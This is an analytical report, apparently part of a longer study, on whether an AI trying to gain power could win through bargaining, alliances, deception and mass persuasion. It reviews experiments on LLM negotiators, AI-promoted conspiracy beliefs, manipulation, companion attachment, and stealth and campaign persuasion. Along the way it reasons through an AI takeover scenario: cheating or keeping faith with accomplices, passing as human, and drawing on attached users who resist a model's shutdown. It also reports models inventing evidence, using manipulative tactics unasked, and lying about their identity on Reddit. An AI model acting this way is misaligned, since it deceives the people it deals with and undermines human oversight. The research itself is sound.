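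In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to sell, rewarding them for the deals they closed. They scored each deal from 0 (the seller's worst possible contract) to 1 (its best), with a penalty for no deal. With identical training settings, the smallest model (2.3 billion parameters) gained only 0.001, while the largest (31 billion) gained 0.078. They chose not to fit a scaling law because they had trained each model only once and the two smaller models differed in design from the larger ones.

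A faster learning rate changed the results considerably. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.601, ahead of the much more powerful Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) in the same role. Even before training, it had scored about as well as they did, so general ability seems to be a poor guide to bargaining ability. The trained model usually opened by naming specific terms that favoured it, which untrained models rarely did. The gains were less reliable in used-car sales, which the training had not included.

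Newer models don't always negotiate better. *PieArena* had pairs of identical models negotiate a job offer and measured how much of the possible surplus they created. GPT-5 reached 96.0%, up from 80.5% for GPT-4.1, but the later GPT-5.2 reached 92.4%. Pairs of students averaged 87.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0%. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) similarly found that models with better reasoning did not converge on one rational strategy, and that the first number mentioned still swayed them.

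### Conceding, overpaying and breaking budgets

Several of the failures seem to come from agreeing too readily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with AI models in a game of trading coloured chips. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62% of the possible gains and people 59%. But GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave a lot to the other side, and other copies usually accepted them. People asked for more and were refused more often. People and AI never played each other, so the experiment doesn't show who would have won, though a stubborn person might have done well against GPT-4o.

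*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites 2024 research in which people could easily exploit AI negotiators by refusing to give up or by writing messages designed to confuse them.

In the consumer bargaining study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, some buyers' agents spent more than their owners' budgets or paid more than the shop price, and some sellers' agents sold goods for less than they had cost. Buyers' agents with a large budget also settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, although they had been told to pay as little as possible. Other negotiations kept repeating themselves without reaching a deal.

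Better models make fewer of the worst mistakes. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time. The middle group did so 0.6% of the time, and the strongest group never did. A simple program that checks each contract for a loss before signing would prevent this mistake, so the weaker models' failures give little reason to expect AI negotiators to stay harmless.

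### Coalitions and accomplices

An AI that needed allies would face a further problem if they knew it was an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 people were put into groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, the players labelled AI earned about 18% less. They were part of 83.5% of the final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human, but most of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the agreements they did join.

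The penalty didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds each group played together, and describing the AI as acting for a human didn't clearly reduce it either. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), a laboratory experiment with a real GPT-based agent, also found that people offered less to AI than to another person. However, people were more willing to accept the agent's unfair offers when its earnings might benefit another participant. An AI could avoid the penalty by passing as human, but it would have to keep up the pretence for as long as the alliance lasted.

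Allies also need a reason to believe the AI's promises. Suppose an accomplice does jobs that are each worth £300 to the AI. The AI pays £100 after each job, and the accomplice will quit if it ever fails to pay. Cheating saves the AI £100 but loses it a profit of £200 on every future job. If the chance of another job after each one is *p*, the expected profit from future jobs is £200 × *p* / (1 − *p*), which exceeds £100 only when *p* is above 1/3. Below that, the AI does better by cheating, and a shrewd accomplice wouldn't trust it.

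The most tempting promises are therefore the hardest to believe. An AI that offers someone a fortune after it has taken power would owe the money when it may no longer need that person. It could avoid relying on trust by paying in advance or depositing the money with a third party, but then it must already have the money. Human conspirators face the same problem but still sometimes find followers, because people misjudge the odds or share the cause.

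None of the recent experiments tests whether an AI can keep an alliance together under these conditions. The MIT tournament and *PieArena* scored separate negotiations, and the people in the ten-round coalition game bargained with each other. Cicero's games came closest, because its allies could see whether it had kept its word and retaliate on the next turn. But Cicero is a 2022 system, and each alliance lasted one game at most. Keeping promises also takes a reliable memory, and the AI shop manager that lost track of its own lateness policy could easily have forgotten what it had promised an accomplice.

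## How far people can be deceived or manipulated by AI

An AI that never meant to keep its promises to an accomplice could still get help if the accomplice didn't realise it was lying. The experiments on persuasion and negotiation mostly tested the skill premise by measuring how well AI argues and bargains. The premise also depends on how easy people are to fool, since even an unskilled liar can deceive credulous people.

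### Two views of gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are hard to fool because they compare a new claim with what they already believe, look for good reasons, and judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. If the claim fails these checks, they mostly carry on as before, which would help explain why propaganda has so often had less effect than its sponsors hoped.

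The opposing view is that a persuader can exploit people's weaknesses. People can't check facts in the middle of a conversation, they respond to fear and flattery, and they tend to trust anyone who seems to be on their side.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) derives opposite predictions from the two views. If people recognise strong arguments, AI should be more persuasive when it argues for true claims, because they have more and better evidence behind them. If people accept anything that looks like a fact, AI should be just as persuasive with falsehoods, and might do even better because it can invent whatever evidence the listener would find most convincing.

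Mercier's view also suggests that crude emotional pressure should achieve little and that people should become wary of an adviser with a hidden aim. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford predicts that if made-up facts poison the models, people will trust them less in the longer term.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Fact-checking software judged 91% of the theories to be false. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

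| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them. One participant was 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, and 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied some invented evidence.

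In the first experiment, people also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking AI's, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. This doesn't fit Stafford's prediction, but nobody had yet told them about the lies. They had also chosen theories they found half plausible, so the AI promoting the theory was partly agreeing with them.

The results on large changes of belief fit Mercier's view better. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting the theory moved only 7% that far. The results on what people would say in public also fit his view better. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would probably post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage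 points. After an AI promoted the theory, that proportion rose by at most 8.8 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People seem to take more care when their reputation is at stake than when they privately rate their belief on a slider, which is somewhat reassuring about harmful plans that need people to act.

People want reasons, or at least something that looks like reasons. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of a debunking AI. Only the version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did clearly worse than the standard one, reducing belief by about seven points less. A version that wrote half as many words was about as effective as the standard one. The two sets of experiments suggest that people want evidence but often can't tell, during a conversation, whether it is real.

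### The effect of an accuracy instruction

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about 60%, while its debunking worked roughly as well as before. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, GPT-4o failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. By a rough calculation, these conversations account for a little under half of the drop.

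In the rest, GPT-4o mostly had to rely on a misleading selection of true facts, which researchers call paltering. It still raised belief 64% as much as standard GPT-4o did without the instruction.

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in it fell by 14.0 points. The other three models in that experiment mostly complied. Fact-checking software rated 40.7% of Claude's claims in favour of the theories as false, compared with 82.1% of Grok's and 88.6% of Gemini's.

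Developers can therefore make an AI much less willing to mislead people, but this doesn't support the skill premise, which is about ability rather than willingness. Someone who wants to spread a falsehood can leave out the accuracy instruction or choose a more compliant model, and an AI with harmful aims of its own might not follow the instruction.

### Trying to manipulate people and succeeding

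An AI that often tries to manipulate people may not often succeed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured attempts and success separately, in nine studies run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

Some participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky fund, and was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version that also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

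An AI judge checked replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version of Gemini told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version that wasn't. These rates are approximate, because the judge's labels matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult examples. But Gemini clearly used some of these tactics without being asked to.

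The next table covers people who initially leaned against the position that the AI or the cards promoted. It gives the share who switched sides.

| Subject | Information cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investments, the AI told to manipulate did only slightly better than the AI with just a hidden goal, and neither difference was statistically significant. On policy, it had used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. People were less likely to adopt the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the tactics may not have caused the differences. For example, an AI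 might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

Manipulation did help in the health studies, where only the version told to manipulate beat the cards. The cards in these studies contained reviews supposedly written by other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had.

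Akbulut and colleagues also offered people choices that seemed to involve real money. About 61% of those who had talked to either AI about investments staked some of a bonus of a few dollars on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. Talking to an AI about policy or health made no statistically significant difference to how many people gave up part of a bonus. It is evidently easier to change what someone thinks about a fund than to get them to pay for a supplement, even out of a small bonus.

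### Advice from an assistant with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how an AI assistant with hidden aims affects everyday decisions. They gave 233 people imaginary choices that were either financial, such as what to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again. One assistant tried to help, another secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same using established psychological tactics.

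In the financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the helpful assistant, 28.3% and 35.8%, both far below 60%. In the emotional scenarios, the rate was about 42% with either manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the helpful one. The psychological tactics did not increase the number of harmful choices in either set of scenarios.

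These results are evidence against the idea that people notice a persuader's motives. At least three-quarters of participants called each manipulative assistant helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of participants whose manipulative assistant used no special tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant used them. More may have been suspicious, since participants weren't asked directly. The tactics seem to have made the ulterior motive easier to notice.

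The participants had nothing to lose, however. A person choosing between imaginary products has little reason to read the reviews or ask a friend, and might assume that the assistant knows the right answer. The experiment shows that people readily defer to an assistant when mistakes have no consequences.

A financial incentive to be careful may not be enough to protect people. Gausen describes games in which 16,000 people talked to a partner who might be an AI and who was trying to get secret information from them. They had an incentive not to share it with an AI, but AI systems still extracted secrets at what Gausen calls a superhuman level. She gives no figures for this advantage in her talk, and a secret in a game is worth much less than a password at work.

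### Arguing back less with a machine

People seem to drop some of their defences when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial position.

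Participants who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something they think can't change its mind. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed, or said that it couldn't truly hold an opinion. Arguing back is how people find the weak points in a case, so they are easier to persuade when they don't do it.

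*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes experiments by Louise Lu, Adam Duhachek and Zakary Tormala that suggest another reason. People read a message that opposed their view on a policy such as vaccination. Those who thought AI had written it were more open to it than those who thought a person had. They saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

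Mercier could accept all this. If people judge a speaker partly by motive, a speaker who appears to have no motive will pass that check. But the check works badly against an AI that does have an aim, because experience with human salesmen and politicians teaches people to look for the wrong signs.

Some evidence suggests limits on AI's ability to persuade people. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that AI's lack of a body and people's distrust of new technology would make it less persuasive, but also said that people might trust machines more. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved in a debate were more critical of its arguments. People may be more open to an AI that gives them information than to one they see as an opponent. Someone who doesn't bother to argue about morning exercise may also be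 less passive when an AI asks them to break the law.

### A month with an AI companion

A persuader who has known someone for a month has advantages over a stranger. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) studied how such a relationship with an AI affects people. The researchers, from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it only once.

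The researchers used a steering vector to control how hard the AI tried to form a relationship. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity while it is running. Adding this one made the AI warmer and more inclined to talk about itself, and subtracting it made the AI colder and more formal. The researchers varied the amount to test five levels of warmth.

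At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to four points. But people's sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the warm versions. People who had talked to a warm version also became more interested in having an AI companion. So they came to want the AI more while enjoying it less, a combination that psychologists associate with addiction.

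About 23% of participants individually showed this pattern. It also appeared with the cold versions, so the warm versions didn't cause most of those cases. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warm versions caused one additional case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal and emotional matters.

People became most attached to a moderately warm AI, and the warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than the version that produced the most attachment. A month of conversations with a warm AI did not measurably improve people's emotional health or social lives compared with a month of conversations with a cold one.

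At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. They were about twice as likely to do this after a month as after a single conversation. This is better evidence of attachment than a questionnaire answer, but saying goodbye takes very little effort.

### Attachment that nobody aimed at

The companionship study shows that people can grow attached to an AI, but not what an AI could do with that attachment, because the AI in the study wasn't trying to get anything from anyone. Participants relied somewhat more on the warm versions, for example by acting on their advice, but only by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. Nobody has tested whether a person who is attached to an AI would take a serious risk for it, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't approve the experiment.

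People's attachment to an AI can affect events even when nobody plans it. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Users who had grown fond of the older model protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. As far as anyone knows, nobody had set out to get users to campaign for the model, but their protests were the kind of help that would be useful to an AI trying to avoid being switched off.

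There is also evidence of much graver harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that widely available chatbots have influenced young people towards self-harm and dangerous behaviour. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of mental health crises and lawsuits over the deaths of young users. In some widely reported cases, people's delusions began or worsened during long conversations with a chatbot that kept agreeing with them. These cases show that AI can contribute to extreme outcomes, but individual reports can't establish how common they are or what would have happened without the chatbot. Gausen describes the understanding of these causal links as still quite immature.

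Ordinary training could produce this kind of influence by accident. Developers commonly train models to give the replies people prefer in short conversations. Kirk and colleagues point out that a warm AI is most appealing in such conversations, so the training may favour warmth and flattery that people would later tire of. Accidental influence also occurs outside companionship. MIT Sloan describes "persuasion bombing", in which a model argues for its own answer when a professional tries to check it. A doctor or consultant may then approve a mistake even though nobody intended to deceive them.

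Influence directed at a goal is harder, because the AI has to get a particular person to do a particular thing. A chatbot that deepens a user's delusion hasn't chosen the user or the delusion, so this kind of influence would be little help to a plan that needed an engineer to open a valve at a particular time. Having many users who are attached to the AI might make this easier. Suppose a million people talk to an AI every day and one in 10,000 would do something risky if it asked. The AI would have 100 potential helpers if it could identify them, but they would be scattered at random and probably wouldn't include the engineer.

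### Who is most susceptible

People differ greatly in how easily AI can persuade them. Costello and colleagues estimated how much the beliefs of similar people would differ if an AI argued for a conspiracy theory with some of them and against it with others. The difference was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most persuadable quarter.

Attitudes to AI best predicted how easily people were persuaded. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but people who used it often were harder to persuade, possibly because they had seen it make more mistakes. People with more education were slightly harder to persuade. Age, race, religion and political views made no reliable difference.

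Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful choices in the financial scenarios. Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more may have done so too, but the study had so few participants that those two results could be due to chance. The study excluded people whose physical or mental health might put them at risk, as careful experiments usually do, so much of the evidence leaves out the people most likely to be harmed.

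Results from one country may not hold in another. In the DeepMind studies, Indian participants differed from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to commit money or agree to further steps on health and policy, but the conversations and cards strengthened their existing beliefs less often.

### Corrections, warnings and labels

Corrections worked well in the conspiracy experiments. After an AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points more sceptical than when they started. The participant who had become 99% sure of a theory about aircraft trails ended up 10% sure.

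The researchers knew which claims were false, though, and corrected them within minutes. Outside an experiment, someone first has to discover that a private conversation took place and that it was misleading. The correction was also a persuasive AI conversation, so its success is partly more evidence that people are easy to persuade. The researchers rightly didn't leave people misled, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

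Other evidence on how long effects last is mixed. AI's effect on opinions about British policies had mostly disappeared when researchers followed it up. But when Costello's team used AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories they already believed, the reduction in belief was still present two months later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes this earlier result as large and durable. A true belief may last longer because the rest of the world keeps confirming it, which would put persuaders who rely on lies at a disadvantage over time. The same paper also found that such conversations didn't give people a lasting ability to spot false claims by themselves.

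Warnings seem to work less well than corrections. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably make it less persuasive. But that AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, so people who were persuaded despite the warning may have been judging its evidence sensibly. A warning might do more against an AI that was lying, particularly if the warning listed which claims to check.

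Labels that identify AI may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive, and in the experiments that Walsh and Tomaino describe, people were more receptive when they believed the source was AI. In group bargaining, however, people gave worse terms to players labelled as AI. Labels may therefore protect people better in bargaining than against persuasion.

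## Why large effects in experiments have not become mass influence

In nearly all the experiments described above, participants had agreed to talk to an AI, usually for money. The reach premise concerns the earlier step of getting people's attention. The best test so far is a preregistered field experiment from November 2026, in which a chatbot had eight weeks to influence its users and moved them about a tenth as far as a single openly persuasive conversation did.

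### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describe building their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app. They recruited registered voters from three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks:

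- Stealth (1,422 people): the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
- Control (1,106 people): the chatbot had no such instruction.
- Single conversation (632 people): the chatbot had no such instruction either, but the final survey included one conversation in which an AI openly argued against the participant's view.

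Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Opinion on whether the government should pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with stealth persuasion, which could easily be chance, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen it partly because many everyday subjects lead to it, such as jobs, money and automation. By comparison, only 0.04% of conversations on the service were about abortion. But after five weeks, two-thirds of the stealth group had not come across basic income. The researchers then gave everyone an economic news story and some suggested topics about money, which roughly doubled the number of people reached. At the end, 40% of the stealth group had still not seen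 basic income mentioned, and the chatbot had raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

The other reason is that the argument was weak even when people heard it. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Being in the stealth group raised the proportion of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the group's average shift would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. It was actually 0.034, or about 0.07 for each person who heard the argument. The tenfold gap is therefore roughly a factor of two because some people never heard the argument, multiplied by a factor of five because it moved the others less.

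Some of that factor of five is probably due to the effect fading over time. The estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the final survey, though these people may differ from everyone else. Hearing it more often made no detectable difference, but this is a poor test of repetition because the third of people with the most predicted openings heard it only 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the third with the fewest.

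The models themselves were persuasive enough. In a separate experiment with open conversations about basic income, the same two models moved people by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. Before the main study, paid participants discussed social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction to present it favourably to some of them. The instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden instructions seem to work moderately well when people are already discussing the subject.

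Participants partly noticed the attempt to persuade them. The stealth group was slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased or say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They didn't use it any less during the study, but they earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to persuade people effectively and undetected by changing only a chatbot's instructions. A determined company could also train a model specifically to persuade, or feed it slanted sources, and people might have been using its assistant for years instead of a month. But few people have firm views on basic income, so the same method would probably achieve less on an issue like immigration, where more people do.

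### Five numbers multiplied together

The size of any mass influence campaign can be written as a product:

people persuaded = people targeted × share reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

The experiments in earlier sections mostly measured the last two numbers. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, also measured how many people engage. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

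In one experiment, a conversation with Claude about college fees for illegal immigrants raised support for lower fees by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, about 5 points (38%) of that increase remained. The table applies these figures to an imaginary campaign aimed at half of all American adults.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| People targeted | 130 million |
| Share reached | 100% (everyone sees the advertisement) |
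| Share who engage | 0.88% |
| Effect per conversation | 13 percentage points |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 38% |
| People persuaded | about 57,000 |

That is about one in every 2,300 people targeted, and even this is optimistic. The total would fall to 19,000 if the advertisement reached only a third of them, to 22,000 if only 15% of the effect lasted instead of 38%, and to about 7,400 if both were true.

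Doubling either a model's persuasive effect or the share of people who answer the advertisement doubles the number of people persuaded. But that share has much more room to grow. At 0.88%, it could in principle increase more than a hundredfold, while an effect of 13 percentage points can't increase even eightfold without passing 100. A way of getting more people to talk to an AI would therefore add much more to its mass influence than better arguments would.

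The formula wrongly treats the steps as independent. Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who came from the advertisement. An effect measured on the first group may therefore overstate the effect on the second. People who raise politics with a chatbot unprompted may also be harder to persuade, because they tend to have settled opinions already.

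### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues also calculated what it would cost to change one person's mind for at least a month. They tried three ways of finding people to talk to a chatbot.

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | $74 |

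Conventional campaigning with video advertisements that viewers can't skip costs an estimated $100 per persuaded voter. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the cost for AI at $48 to $75 and concludes that persuasion is now very cheap, at least in theory.

This comparison depends heavily on how much of each method's effect is assumed to survive outside an experiment. Videos will do less in real life, where viewers don't have to watch them carefully. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the videos' effect would survive, and the median answer was 14%. The study used the lowest answer, 1%, but assumed that the chatbots would keep their full effect. With the median, the cost of video falls from $100 to about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbots lost the same proportion of their effect, they would cost between $340 and $530. That may underestimate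 the chatbots, because somebody who answers an advertisement has chosen to talk. The chatbots were also early-2025 models or older, and later ones have been more persuasive. Still, the figures don't establish that AI is the cheaper method.

A campaign that recruited people through Prolific would also struggle to spend much money on AI persuasion. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, while a month of unskippable video could reach 42 million people. Talking to every Prolific user would gain the campaign about 5,500 votes.

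### Candidates and telephone calls

Election experiments show how much an AI can shift voters' opinions once it has their attention. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) describes experiments that randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election. In the United States, about six minutes with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opinions moved by roughly 10 points, according to *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News).

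These effects are several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. The smaller American effect may reflect how settled opinions of Donald Trump were by 2024, which would fit Simon's argument that a view is harder to change once someone holds it. But the participants had all signed up for a study, so nearly all of them engaged, and the experiment can't show how many voters would talk to such an AI without being recruited.

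An AI that can make phone calls can start a conversation instead of waiting for someone to open an app. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*, describes an experiment in which an AI called about 4,300 American adults to discuss government spending on either defence or aid to the poor. The calls lasted two or three minutes. According to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, the AI used GPT-4o and 14 synthetic voices, asked for the person's opinion and then argued the other side.

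On average, people moved towards the position the AI argued for, and the voice's apparent gender made no meaningful difference. An AI evidently doesn't need long written replies to have some effect, although the experiment didn't compare it with human callers. Everyone called belonged to a paid survey panel and knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. Nobody has reported how many strangers would stay on the line with one.

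### The 2026 midterm elections

The American midterms of November 2026 were the first good opportunity for campaigns to use much more persuasive AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns whose chatbots could hold thousands of text conversations with voters a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used them although he is generally against AI, and called this probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

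Tadepalli looked for evidence that any of this worked and found almost none. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in touch with it for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters texted, that is 1,700 replies and perhaps 170 to 340 longer exchanges. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as those in Chen's experiment, the campaign would gain about 85 lasting supporters.

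Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. If the advertisements had produced a late swing toward them, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

The response rate is the most useful of these figures because it measures a step that experiments skip. The advertisements are weaker evidence, because AI mainly makes a video cheaper to produce. Viewers can't argue with a video, so it lacks much of what made AI persuasive in the experiments. The election result is weaker still, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

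Tadepalli's other examples come from online propaganda. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations described five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, which means none had found a real audience. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

### Why the experiments might mislead

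Simon, Tadepalli and Linch all doubt, for slightly different reasons, that AI persuades people as well in the wider world as it does in experiments. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, thinks persuading people is easier than getting their attention, which is scarce. Hackenburg's team had already raised this problem about their own results, accepting that AI's influence may depend on whether people are willing to have long, effortful conversations about politics (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025).

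Tadepalli adds that even once persuasion has begun, experiments make it unusually easy, because volunteers may not hold their beliefs very strongly and they treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default. A canvasser on a doorstep has to earn a hearing before making any argument. Linch gives more weight to a general impression of AI's effects on the world than to the experiments, and expects those effects to be more visible if AI were as good as a professional. Linch admits to moderate uncertainty about this.

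Two academics interviewed for a *Science* feature in August 2026 were also sceptical. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of the feature, reports that Brendan Nyhan compared the alarm about AI to earlier panics about new media, many of which proved exaggerated. Robb Willer suggested that people have studied persuasion for so long that its effectiveness may already be nearer its upper limit than its lower one.

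### Slow adoption and invisible effects

Perhaps the effects are small because few people have seriously tried to produce them. Campaigns have had only one election cycle with models that beat champion debaters, and candidates like Parsi adopted them reluctantly. This explanation is weaker for foreign propagandists, who don't share that reluctance and have been using language models since at least 2024. But the operations in OpenAI's first report used older models, mostly to write posts, where an AI can't answer objections.

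Some commercial models also refuse to spread falsehoods, and researchers have practical and ethical reasons not to test how manipulative a model could be. Linch therefore thinks that both experiments and ordinary use may understate what existing models can do. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be subtle, so their result is a fair estimate of what subtle persuasion can achieve, but not of what a reckless company could achieve.

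The effects could also be real but too small to see. In the eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues compared 2,566 people in randomly assigned groups and still couldn't distinguish a shift of 1 percentage point from no shift. Election results have no control group, and the polls were off by four points. A one-point effect could decide a close election without anyone being able to detect it afterwards. The midterms are good evidence against an effect of 20 points across the electorate, which would be very hard to miss.

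### The covert Reddit experiment

The best evidence that experiments understate AI's ability to persuade comes from a study that most ethics committees would not allow. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to write comments from several accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. According to Linch, the accounts changed people's minds more successfully than 98% of the forum's real users did. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

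OpenAI had tested the same model, GPT-4o, on arguments in the style of this forum, and contractors' ratings placed it at about the 78th percentile. Linch finds the exact percentile less important than how easily the AI lied about who it was. It posed as a rape victim, a counsellor for abuse victims and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch considers this more realistic than a more ethical experiment, because an AI trying to take power wouldn't follow research ethics either.

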